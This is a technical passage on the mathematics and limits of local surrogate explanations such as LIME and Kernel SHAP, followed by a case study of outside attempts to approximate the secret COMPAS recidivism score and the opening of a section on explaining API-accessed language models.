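### The width of the kernel

In an earlier analysis, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a variant of LIME in which the kernel measures the distance between the actual values and does not count changed bins. They assumed a linear model, samples from a bell curve with the same spread for every feature, and no complexity penalty. If a(j) is the model's coefficient, the surrogate's weight is:

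β(j) = −a(j) × θ(j) / [α(j) × (1 − α(j))]

α(j) is the share of the samples that falls in the input's own bin after the kernel has reweighted them. θ(j) is proportional to the height of the reweighted bell curve at the bin's upper edge minus its height at the lower edge. If the two heights are equal, θ(j) is zero and the feature disappears from the explanation, however large a(j) is. This happens when the reweighted samples are centred on the middle of the bin. For samples with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an input of 0.5 and a bin from 0 to 0.67, it happens at a kernel width of about 0.7.

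Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight unused features added. At a width of 1, LIME gave x₁ and x₂ weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, and gave the unused features roughly zero. At a width of 0.53, x₁ kept its weight but the weight of x₂ vanished. Even the better result, at a width of 1, is hard to read literally, because x₁ and x₂ have equally large effects on the function.

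In the default software, the width cannot do this to a linear model, but it does affect other models. For a non-linear model trained on wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg found a feature whose weight changed sign as they varied the width. A model's owner could therefore present the same fact about an applicant as an advantage or a disadvantage by changing only the width.

The loan example shows a milder version of the effect. The table gives the fit for three kernels. The model's own scores are 0.90 for the applicant and 0.20 for someone with neither advantage.

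| Kernel | Weight for high income | Weight for no arrears | Constant (score with neither) | Surrogate's score for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely narrow | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| σ² = 1 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| All four points count equally | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.125 | 0.825 |

The narrow kernel recovers the exact effect of losing each advantage alone, 0.4 and 0.6. But it predicts a score of −0.10 for an applicant with neither advantage, which is impossible for a probability. The wide kernel averages each advantage's effect over the cases where the other is present and where it is absent. Garreau and von Luxburg state that all weights shrink to zero as the kernel narrows, and this happens in their paper's experiments, which keep the software's ridge penalty. Plain least squares on these four points, without that penalty, gives the values in the table instead.

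Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d), while Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, give ¾√d. Under either formula, a sample in which every feature has changed bin still counts 40 to 50 per cent as much as one in which none has. Shrestha and colleagues argue that a kernel this wide is not truly local. Garreau and von Luxburg consider the default satisfactory because weights are erratic when the kernel is narrow. Both points are sound, since a wider kernel gives steadier weights but also makes the explanation less specific to the applicant.

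### Kernel SHAP

The most widely used alternative to LIME is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. A component's Shapley value is its average effect when components are added one at a time, in every possible order. The number of queries needed to compute the values exactly doubles with each extra component, so Lundberg and Lee also devised an approximation called Kernel SHAP.

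Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of linear surrogate as LIME but uses a different kernel. For a sample that keeps s of M components, the weight, as Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) set it out in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, is:

π = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s components from M. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, so those two cases are exact constraints. The constant must equal the model's output with every component absent, and the constant plus all the weights must equal the model's output for the original input.

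In the loan example, the constraints fix the constant at 0.2 and make the two weights add up to 0.7. Each of the other two samples has a kernel weight of ½, so the fit minimises:

½ × (0.2 + w(a) − 0.3)² + ½ × (0.2 + w(b) − 0.5)²

The solution is w(a) = 0.25 and w(b) = 0.45. These are also the Shapley values. Income adds 0.4 if it comes after the clean record and 0.1 if it comes before, for an average of 0.25.

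LIME gave the same two weights as SHAP when all points counted equally, but this match depends on there being only two components. If a model outputs 1 only when three components are all present, LIME with equally counted points gives each component a weight of ¼, while SHAP gives each ⅓ so that the weights add up to 1.

Because the SHAP surrogate must match the model exactly at the two ends, it is less accurate in between. For this applicant with a lower income, it gives 0.65, while LIME with σ² = 1 gives 0.56 and the model itself gives 0.5. SHAP suits someone who wants the whole difference of 0.7 divided among the features.

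### Decision trees

A decision tree divides the possible inputs into rectangular regions and gives one output for each. Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what the default software returns for such models, assuming that every region's sides are parallel to the axes and that each region fits inside one cell of LIME's grid of bins. A larger region can be cut into pieces that fit. With a wide kernel, a feature's weight is the average output over the cells in the applicant's bin for that feature, minus the average over the other cells.

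A model that uses income and age, with four bins for each, might give a score of 1 to people in the top bin for both and 0 to everyone else. For an applicant in the top income bin and the youngest age bin, LIME gives income a weight of ¼, because people with top incomes score 1 only in the oldest of the four age bins, and everyone with a lower income scores 0. But this applicant's score is 0 and would stay at 0 at any income.

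A narrower kernel doesn't solve this problem, because the kernel depends only on how many features have changed bin, not on how far they have moved. It gives the same weight to an applicant in the next age bin as to one three bins away. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed the effect on a trained tree. The tree was flat around two of the inputs they explained, but LIME's explanations still contained large weights. They expect such accidental alignments to be rarer with many features, and suggest a kernel that depends on the actual distance. The result also applies to random forests, which are common in credit scoring and other work with tabular data.

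### Images

For images, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, studied the default software, which switches each superpixel on or off with equal probability and replaces a missing one with its average colour. If the model is linear and multiplies pixel u by λ(u), the weight of a superpixel is:

β = Σ λ(u) × (original value of pixel u − replacement value of pixel u), summed over the superpixel

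As in the tabular case, the width has no effect, but the replacement colour has a large effect. If a superpixel is a single even colour, replacing it with its average changes nothing, so its weight is zero. LIME could therefore miss a patch of smooth white snow even if the model depended on it.

Garreau and Mardaoui also analysed a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel in a certain shape is bright. If the shape lies within one superpixel, LIME gives that superpixel a weight of 1 and the others 0. If the shape stretches across q superpixels, LIME with a wide kernel gives each of them a weight of about 1/2^(q−1). With four superpixels, each gets about 0.125, although hiding any one of them would cut the output from 1 to 0. LIME therefore identifies the relevant superpixels but greatly understates the effect of each one.

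Deep networks are too complicated for an exact formula of this kind, so Garreau and Mardaoui approximated the network with a linear function, using the network's average gradient along a straight path between the original image and the replacement image. For this linear function, the formula gives each superpixel the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Integrated gradients is an established explanation method that multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the change in the pixel's value.

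The two methods agree closely only for simple networks. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the five superpixels that each method ranked highest on 1,000 small images. They measured overlap as the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with twelve layers. On larger photographs, it fell to 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, where the lists typically shared two or three of their five superpixels. Random choice would give about 0.05. The connection between the methods does not hold for a random forest, because its output changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

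The owner of a smooth model can therefore get a rough version of LIME's answer from 20 gradient calculations instead of 1,000 queries. An outsider with black-box access can't calculate integrated gradients directly, but can learn something about them by running LIME.

### Variation between runs

These formulas all assume an unlimited number of samples. Garreau and von Luxburg also prove how many samples are enough for a given accuracy, but their bound is far too cautious to be useful. For ten features with the default settings and outputs between 0 and 1, the bound is about 10²⁰ samples to get within 0.1 of the weights that unlimited sampling would give, with 95 per cent probability. In their experiments, 5,000 samples were enough to come close. As with most sampling methods, quadrupling the number of queries roughly halves the random variation, so an outsider with a strict rate limit will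 get noisier explanations than the model's owner.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, measured how much LIME's explanations varied on artificial data with eight features. A known decision tree used three of the features to split the data into six groups, and a different set of three features determined the label within each group. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one point from each group, and recorded the top three features each time. These features varied from run to run. In several groups, LIME mostly selected the features that separated the groups over those that determined the label within the group. When they drew samples ten times closer to one of these points, LIME selected the three features that determined the label in that group.

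The known answer in this experiment describes the rule that produced the data, and the forest may not have learned that rule exactly. So some of LIME's apparent mistakes could be accurate descriptions of the forest.

More recent measurements found LIME's weights to be stable, but they measured something different from the earlier finding of instability. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) ran standard LIME repeatedly on eight tabular datasets and compared the complete lists of weights. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions, was at least 0.98 on every dataset. A tiny change in two nearly equal weights hardly affects cosine similarity, but it can push one feature out of the top three. A rejected applicant who receives only a short list of reasons would notice that change.

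### Where to sample, and how to score the fit

Changing the width alone may not give a useful neighbourhood. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, argue that samples centred on the input can miss the part of the decision boundary relevant to it. They propose finding the nearest point on the boundary and sampling around that point. For a refused applicant, the surrogate would then describe the model near where refusals turn into acceptances. That is a better basis for advice on how to get accepted, but the surrogate no longer describes how the model behaves at the applicant's own position.

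Whichever neighbourhood an examiner chooses, the usual measure of local fidelity for numerical outputs is the weighted R²:

R² = 1 − Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² / Σ π(z) × (f(z) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the weighted average of the model's outputs. A value of 1 means the surrogate matches the model on every sample with a positive weight. A value of 0 means it does no better than always predicting f̄, and a negative value means it does worse.

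In the loan example, R² is 0.92 when all four points count equally and 0.95 when σ² is 1, and it approaches 1 as the kernel narrows. The narrowest kernel gets an almost perfect score even though its surrogate's prediction is off by 0.3 for an applicant with neither advantage. When that surrogate is scored with all four points counting equally, its R² drops to 0.69. An owner who chooses the kernel can therefore raise the published fidelity without making the explanation more useful.

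R² also depends on whom the surrogate is applied to. Suppose a debt charity uses the surrogate with σ² = 1 for its clients, all of whom have arrears and half of whom have high incomes. The model gives half of them 0.3 and the other half 0.2, while the surrogate gives 0.36 and 0.04 respectively. R² for this group is about −4.8, so the charity would match the model much better by assuming 0.25 for everybody.

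LIME's own samples may be even less representative than this. The default software draws each feature independently, even if two features are closely related in the training data. It may create a 20-year-old with 35 years of employment, and the hidden model will return a score even though its training data included no such person. A surrogate can match the model on thousands of these invented people and still match it poorly on real applicants. Calculating R² on real inputs close to the one being explained would detect this, but that is easier for the model's owner than for an outsider.

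A fidelity score can also be high because the explanation method guarantees it. Nanduri and colleagues evaluated SHAP explanations of a fault detector for power systems and a model of building energy use. They checked whether the constant and weights for each input added up to the model's output, and they report nearly perfect fidelity. Kernel SHAP imposes that equality as a constraint, so the result is weak evidence that the weights describe how the models behave when an input changes.

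### Surrogates that are not linear

If the model curves sharply near the input, a more flexible surrogate should fit it better. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested two alternatives to the linear surrogate, an ordinary decision tree and a neural decision tree, on neural networks with four hidden layers. A neural decision tree is an ordinary tree whose yes-or-no splits are made gradual and then adjusted to match the hidden model. The table shows five of the eight datasets. The R² values are unweighted and computed on perturbed samples, so the problem of unrealistic inputs remains.

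| Dataset | R², linear | R², decision tree | R², neural decision tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

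On California Housing, the linear surrogate has an R² of 0.297, so its weights account for less than a third of the variation in the model's output. Its stability there is 0.999, so a user who repeated the explanation would see almost the same misleading weights every time. The linear surrogate was the most faithful on Ames Housing, however, so using a more flexible surrogate does not always help.

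A path from the neural tree's root to a leaf explains its answer only approximately, although Bouyahia and Kalogeratos maintain that the tree is still readable because a person can trace that path. In an ordinary tree, an input goes either left or right at each split. With the smoothing used in the experiments, an input half a unit above a threshold registers as 0.46, where a hard split would give 1. Every leaf then contributes something to the answer, so no single path accounts for it. None of the study's three measures tests whether people understand the result. On California Housing, an ordinary tree achieved most of the improvement while still giving each answer a single path.

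Shrestha and colleagues used multivariate adaptive regression splines, which join straight segments at bends called knots. They also sampled directly from the neighbourhood of the input, so they did not need to give distant samples less weight. They tested the method, HF-LIME, with five datasets, three types of classifier and six kernel widths. On average, its root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared difference between the surrogate's and the model's outputs) was 64.8 per cent lower than LIME's.

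Most of that gain appears to come from the sampling. LEMON, a 2023 method that combines the same sampling with an ordinary linear surrogate, had an error 47 per cent lower than LIME's. HF-LIME improved on LEMON by a further 32 per cent, but it did worse for a neural network trained on breast cancer data at LIME's default width, where its error was 0.287 and LEMON's was 0.228. An examiner who needs a short list of weights could therefore get much of the benefit by changing the sampling and keeping the linear surrogate.

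The spline is harder to interpret than it may seem. Shrestha and colleagues say it is about as interpretable as linear regression, but the citation for this claim is blank. A spline can represent a straight line with a slope of 0.01 as two pieces that meet at a knot, one with a coefficient of 0.01 and the other with −0.01. HF-LIME combines the coefficients of all the pieces that involve a feature. If it simply adds them, this feature's contribution comes to zero even though the model uses it, and a reader would have to study the individual pieces to notice.

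### Limits that better settings cannot remove

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight explanation methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, all fit a linear function to the model. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error. The paper also proves a "no free lunch" theorem. Let D be the lowest worst-case error that any surrogate of the permitted type can achieve over all inputs. However well a surrogate fits the model in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least D.

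In the loan example, D is 0.075, because the effect of income differs by 0.3 depending on arrears, and a sum of separate weights can at best spread that difference evenly over the four cases. The theorem is trivial if D is zero, as it would be for a tree with four leaves, one for each case. But a tree that reproduced a model with thirty components might need over a billion leaves. The second neighbourhood may also be one that nobody cares about. In practice, the theorem means that no method is best for every purpose, and that anyone giving an explanation should state which neighbourhood it describes.

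In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a stronger result about a narrower group of methods, those that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its weights for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and the model's average output. It is linear if its weights for a sum of functions are the sums of its weights for each function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the hidden model may be any member of a fairly flexible class, such as neural networks. Under these assumptions, the weights can be no better than random guessing for deciding, for example, whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output.

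Suppose a model's score depends only on income, the average score is 0.5, and an applicant's score is 0.9. Completeness requires the weight for income to be 0.4, the difference between the two scores. The weight is 0.4 whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score, so the applicant can't tell from it which would happen.

The theorem does not cover LIME, whose weights are linear but not complete. But the decision-tree example shows that LIME can still give a positive weight to a feature whose changes would have made no difference to the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model to test it directly, which can work better than a more elaborate method. For the applicant, this means resubmitting the application with a slightly higher income, which takes one query and only black-box access.

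## COMPAS, a secret risk score approximated from outside

Courts and jails in the United States use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to score the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Northpointe, the company that owns COMPAS and now trades as equivant, keeps the calculation secret. Journalists and researchers have tried to explain it using the scores and public records of past defendants in Broward County, Florida. They could fit approximations to the scores, but they could not change a defendant's details and get a new score.

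### What recorded scores cannot settle

Having only recorded scores is weaker than black-box access, and it rules out LIME, which needs the model's outputs for altered copies of one input. An outsider can only compare people the county scored, who differ in many ways at once. Older defendants may have longer criminal records and steadier jobs than younger ones, so comparing the two groups mixes the effects of age, criminal record and employment.

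*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after someone entered incorrect data on his COMPAS form. He later found the error but could not show that it had affected his score. Rerunning the form with the correct answer would have told him whether it had, but outsiders could not query COMPAS.

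The public records also lack many of the formula's inputs. COMPAS combines questionnaire answers into subscales, such as "history of violence", and the subscales into a score. Rudin and colleagues could reconstruct all four inputs to the criminal involvement subscale and eight of the nine for history of violence, but none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on drug use. If a missing input is correlated with a recorded one, a fitted model will attribute some of the missing input's effect to the recorded one.

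Recorded scores have two advantages over queries. Every case describes a real person, so the data contain none of the impossible combinations of feature values that LIME can create. The county also produced the scores in its ordinary work, before any outsider examined them, so the vendor could not adjust its answers for a test.

### ProPublica's regression

The news organisation ProPublica published its approximation in 2016. Its reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong.

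COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the vendor labels 1 to 4 as low risk. ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants to predict whether each had scored above 4. With p for the probability of such a score, the main terms were:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.526 + 0.477 × Black + 0.221 × female + 1.308 × (under 25) − 1.356 × (over 45) + 0.269 × (number of prior offences)

Each term except the last either applies in full or not at all, and everyone aged 25 to 45 counts as the same age. Further terms covered other racial groups, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

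For a white man of 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend, the formula gives a 17.9 per cent chance of a higher score. For an otherwise identical Black man, it gives 25.9 per cent. ProPublica's finding that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score comes from the ratio of these two figures, which varies with the type of defendant. If both men have five prior offences, the chances are 45 and 57 per cent, so the Black defendant is only 26 per cent more likely to get a higher score.

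ProPublica also reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had received a medium or high score. This finding compares scores with whether defendants later reoffended, without approximating the formula, so errors in the regression do not affect it.

### Distill-and-Compare

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, fitted two models to ProPublica's data. The first, the mimic model, predicts the COMPAS score. The second, the outcome model, predicts whether the person actually reoffended. Both have the same form, an additive model called iGAM:

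prediction = h₀ + Σ h(i)(x(i)) + Σ h(i, j)(x(i), x(j))

Each h(i) is a curve giving one feature's contribution, and each h(i, j) gives the joint contribution of a pair. The data determine the shape of the curves, so the model does not need broad age groups. Because the contributions are added, an analyst can subtract the outcome model's curve for a feature from the mimic model's curve. Where the difference is positive, the score attaches more risk to that feature than the outcomes support.

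Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose workings were known. One was a published formula that predicts whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It adds 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point for each of two others. The mimic model recovered these weights from the recorded scores and gave zero to every other feature. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and said the score used eight of them. The mimic model gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex, even though they helped predict the outcomes. Recorded scores can therefore show which inputs a formula uses, at least if the data include all of them.

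The mimic model was much less accurate with COMPAS. Its root mean squared error was 2.01 points on the ten-point scale, enough to move many people between "low" and "medium". If scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, guessing 5.5 for everybody would give an error of 2.9. A random forest did no better, with an error of 2.02. Adding 3,000 people lowered the mimic model's error only to 1.98, which suggests that the main problem was missing features rather than too few cases.

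Tan and colleagues devised a test for whether the secret formula uses features missing from the file. If a missing feature affects the score and also helps predict reoffending, the mimic model and the outcome model will both tend to make mistakes on the people for whom it matters, so their errors will be correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores they examined. The test cannot detect a missing feature that affects the score but has no bearing on reoffending, which is the kind a critic of the score would most want to find.

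The two models gave closely similar results for prior offences, and for age between 20 and 70. The mimic model assigned more risk to Black defendants, and less to white defendants, than the outcomes supported, although the outcomes may reflect past discrimination. It also assigned too much risk to women, and ProPublica had likewise found that women were 19.4 per cent more likely than comparable men to get a higher score. But both analyses used the same data, so the same missing features could have distorted both.

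### The lower edge of the scores

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, the published version of their paper, object that both earlier approximations can confuse age with unrecorded answers correlated with it. They tried to isolate the effect of age instead, with the help of the vendor's documentation. The guide for practitioners gives a formula for the risk of violent crime in which every w is an undisclosed weight:

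score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocation and education × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)

Only the two age terms can lower the score, so the lowest possible score at any age should belong to someone who has just been arrested for the first time and has zero on every subscale. If the file contains such a person at most ages, the lower edge of a plot of all the scores against age will show the effect of age alone, because nothing else contributes to those people's scores.

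If the documentation were right, the edge would be a straight line. Rudin and colleagues found that it bends. Using 100 people, they estimated the contribution of age to the raw general score, the number from which the software derives the score of 1 to 10:

- up to 33.27 years: −0.056 × age − 0.181
- from 33.27 to 49.82 years: −0.033 × age − 0.961
- above 49.82 years: −0.021 × age − 1.534

Ageing from 20 to 30 thus lowers the raw score by 0.56, while ageing from 50 to 60 lowers it by only 0.21.

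The method depends on an assumption that Rudin and colleagues could only partly check, because they didn't have defendants' answers to the questions about work or drugs. If every defendant under 25 scored above zero on the employment questions, the edge would be too high at those ages, and part of the bend would be due to employment.

They then subtracted the age contribution from each person's score and used four types of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Including race lowered the error by 2 to 3 per cent, for instance from 0.573 to 0.562 for a linear model. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

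That conclusion is stronger than the figures justify, because accounting for a difference that matters to a defendant can reduce average error only slightly. If two equally large groups differed by 0.22 on the remainder, accounting for that difference would reduce the linear model's error by about as much as accounting for race did. For a defendant in his twenties, a difference of 0.22 is equivalent to four years of age.

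### How race can receive credit for age

ProPublica's age groups are too broad. Rudin and colleagues estimate that the raw score falls by nearly 0.9 between the ages of 25 and 45, a range that ProPublica's regression treats as a single age. In the 2018 version of their paper, they also note that Black defendants in the Broward data tend to be younger than white ones.

The following figures are invented. Suppose a secret formula uses only age, and gives 6 points to a person of 26 and 3 points to a person of 44. The county's file contains 100 Black and 100 white defendants:

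| | Secret score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 26 | 6 | 70 | 30 |
| Aged 44 | 3 | 30 | 70 |
| Average score | | 5.1 | 3.9 |

An analyst who groups everyone aged 25 to 45 together will find that Black defendants score 1.2 points higher on average than white defendants, and will attribute the difference to race. The difference disappears when the analyst uses exact ages, because every 26-year-old has 6 points and every 44-year-old has 3, regardless of race.

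Now suppose that all the Black defendants were 26 and all the white defendants 44. A model that used only race would match every score, although the formula ignores race. More records with the same pattern would not expose the mistake, but a single query that changed only the age would. A surrogate's close fit to recorded scores therefore does not establish which inputs the secret formula uses.

Broad age groups would cause this error even if the effect of age were linear, so the objection to ProPublica's regression does not depend on the effect being curved. Fitting a straight line to a curved effect can cause a similar error. The 2018 version of Rudin and colleagues' paper described ProPublica's model as linear in age, and the 2020 version corrected this to say that the model used three age groups.

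The invented figures cannot be used to work out how much of ProPublica's 45 per cent comes from age. The race coefficient may also reflect questionnaire answers that are missing from the file. If Black defendants more often say they have trouble finding a well-paid job, and COMPAS raises their scores for it, then their scores really are higher than those of white defendants with the same age and record. The formula would be using a proxy for race, and a regression on public data could not distinguish this from a poor adjustment for age.

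The three approximations give different accounts of the same score:

| | ProPublica | Tan and colleagues | Rudin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they fitted | Whether the score was above 4 | The score from 1 to 10 | The raw score |
| Treatment of age | Three groups | A flexible curve | Three joined lines along the lower edge |
| Finding on age | Under-25s 2.5 times as likely to score above 4 | Low risk at 18 and 19, otherwise close to outcomes up to 70 | Highest risk for the youngest, then falling |
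| Finding on prior offences | Each one raises the chance of a higher score | Close to outcomes | Weak dependence on criminal history |
| Finding on race | Black defendants 45 per cent more likely to score above 4 | More risk for Black defendants than outcomes support | At most weak dependence |

Tan and colleagues' mimic model and Rudin and colleagues' estimate disagree even about teenagers, whom the first puts at low risk and the second at the highest. Only 3 per cent of the defendants in the file are between 18 and 20. An outsider who could query COMPAS would settle the matter by changing the age on a few forms. In a study that Rudin and colleagues cite, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici searched all the models that approximate COMPAS well for those that depended most and least on race. Reporting that range is more honest than choosing one good fit and treating its coefficients as those of COMPAS.

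### The vendor's replies

*Machine Bias*, the ProPublica article that made COMPAS widely known, reports that Northpointe described the basics of its formula before publication, including education and employment, but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. The company, later renamed Equivant, rejected the findings in its *Response to ProPublica*, which alleges misspecified regression models, among other errors, and a false conclusion of racial bias. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel also concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and failed to show bias.

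ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends the regression as a test of whether race is related to high scores after controlling for age, gender and criminal history. The reporters add that the racial gap remained when they also controlled for future offences. That extra control does not answer the later objection that the regression's age groups are too broad.

The vendor, equivant, also points out in *Continuing the Conversation On Bias* that COMPAS does not use data on race. This does not contradict ProPublica's figures, because age, criminal history or answers about work can act as proxies for race.

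A second exchange followed in 2020, when the *Harvard Data Science Review* published Rudin and colleagues' article with commentaries. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes and responds to their main points.

Jackson and Mendoza responded to the bend in the age curve by writing that the practitioners' guide gives only a "clearly informal description" and that variable transformations are beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues replied that the description is an equation. The company's answer did not deny that COMPAS transforms age, which makes the bend more credible. People outside the company used recorded scores to find that its published formula was at least incomplete, the best result that any of the approximations achieved.

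The company's technical objections have some force. Rudin and colleagues argued that age plays no further part in the score, since their models predicted the remainder equally well with and without it. Jackson and Mendoza noted that the models "without age" still included age at first arrest, which a flexible model can use to partly infer a person's age. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had found no dependence on age at first arrest, but the comparison still does not fully isolate the effect of age.

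Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the article had counted charges, and one arrest can produce several charges. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis with arrests, a clearer relationship with criminal history began to appear. Their earlier finding that criminal history hardly matters may therefore be partly due to counting charges instead of arrests.

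The number of inputs was also in dispute. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the 137 questionnaire items concern a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26 of them, but question whether the county needs to collect the rest.

Anyone with the formula could have resolved these disputes quickly. Jackson and Mendoza wrote that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and logic. Rudin and colleagues observe that the people being scored do not have this access. They also report that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent.

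### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin had made a more general argument in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation that matched a black box on every input could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and the people those inputs describe receive a false account of their own cases. Rudin concludes that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, which people can read directly, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards.

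The argument depends on interpretable models being accurate enough, and for predicting reoffending the evidence is good. Rudin and colleagues cite studies in which simple models of age and criminal history predicted as well as complicated ones. One such model predicts an arrest if the person meets any of three conditions:

- a man aged 19 or 20
- aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences
- any age with more than three prior offences

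Rudin and colleagues do not recommend using this rule, but they value that anyone can see what it does and criticise it. Tan and colleagues' outcome models provide some independent support. Their linear model and random forest each had a 0.73 chance of ranking a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender.

Rudin and colleagues explain this with the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for when many different models predict almost equally well on the same data. If there are many such models, at least one may be simple. The effect is also an argument against approximation, because someone who trains a complicated model and then approximates it has chosen one of these models before checking whether a readable one would predict about as well.

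A readable model also helps people catch errors and decide how much weight to give a score. Rudin and colleagues found a defendant with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had the lowest possible COMPAS score for violence. They suspected a data error but could not confirm it. A judge who knows how many points a score gives for age and criminal history can decide how far to adjust it for something the form omits, such as a drug treatment programme. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS partly because the score is only advisory. But the law professor Brandon Garrett pointed out that a judge understands the secret calculation no better than the defence does.

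One argument for secrecy is that companies need it to recover the cost of developing a model. Rudin and colleagues accept this in general, but argue that academics already produce good models of reoffending at no cost to the courts. Their argument is much weaker in fields where only a company has the data or the money to build a model. A secret model can also be simple enough to interpret. Rudin and colleagues report that Northpointe described COMPAS as logistic regression with a few transformed variables. Such a model would be quite readable if the company published the weights.

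In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, as summarised by Rudin and colleagues, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova argues that a simple model may make bias from unrepresentative data no easier to detect, and that simplicity may conflict with other kinds of fairness. She cites studies of a health-care algorithm and of commercial face-analysis systems in which basic statistics on the results were enough to reveal serious unfairness. Rudin and colleagues reply that the Rashomon effect may allow a model to be both simple and fair, and that readable models help with typing errors and legal rights as well as bias. Both claims are plausible, but neither shows that reading a formula is enough to tell whether its training data were biased.

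The accuracy evidence also comes from a problem that suits short rules. A reader can understand age and number of arrests directly, but not the pixels of a photograph, so a short rule for predicting reoffending has no obvious counterpart for recognising a face. Rudin and colleagues limit their conclusion to products where black boxes bring no clear empirical benefit and misunderstanding them can do serious harm, a description that fits COMPAS much better than an image network.

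The most practical reply is that the people who need an explanation often cannot choose the model. A county can replace COMPAS, but a defendant, a journalist or an outside researcher has to deal with the score the county uses. Rudin and colleagues were in that position, and their finding about age came from partially reconstructing a black box. Their attempt worked better than the others because they examined one input, stated the assumptions they needed to draw conclusions from the scores, and published their analysis so that the vendor and others could challenge it.

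## Local approximation of language models reached through an API

Large language models are easier to query than COMPAS, whose critics could not send it altered questionnaires. Anyone with an account can send a language model altered prompts, paying for each one, through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. LIME needs only this kind of access, but Ribeiro and colleagues designed it for classifiers, which return a number for each class, while a language model returns text.

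### Turning an answer into a number

LIME's surrogate predicts a number by adding up weights, so the examiner must first choose a score that converts every answer into a number. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compared several. The most direct is the model's own probability of producing its original answer. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the original answer has n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, the score for a perturbed prompt x is:

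S(x) = (1/n) × Σ log p(yₜ, given x and the earlier tokens of the answer), summed over all n tokens

Suppose the answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 under the full prompt. The score is (−0.22 − 0.69)/2, or about −0.46. If deleting a sentence from the prompt lowers the first probability to 0.4, the score falls to −0.80.

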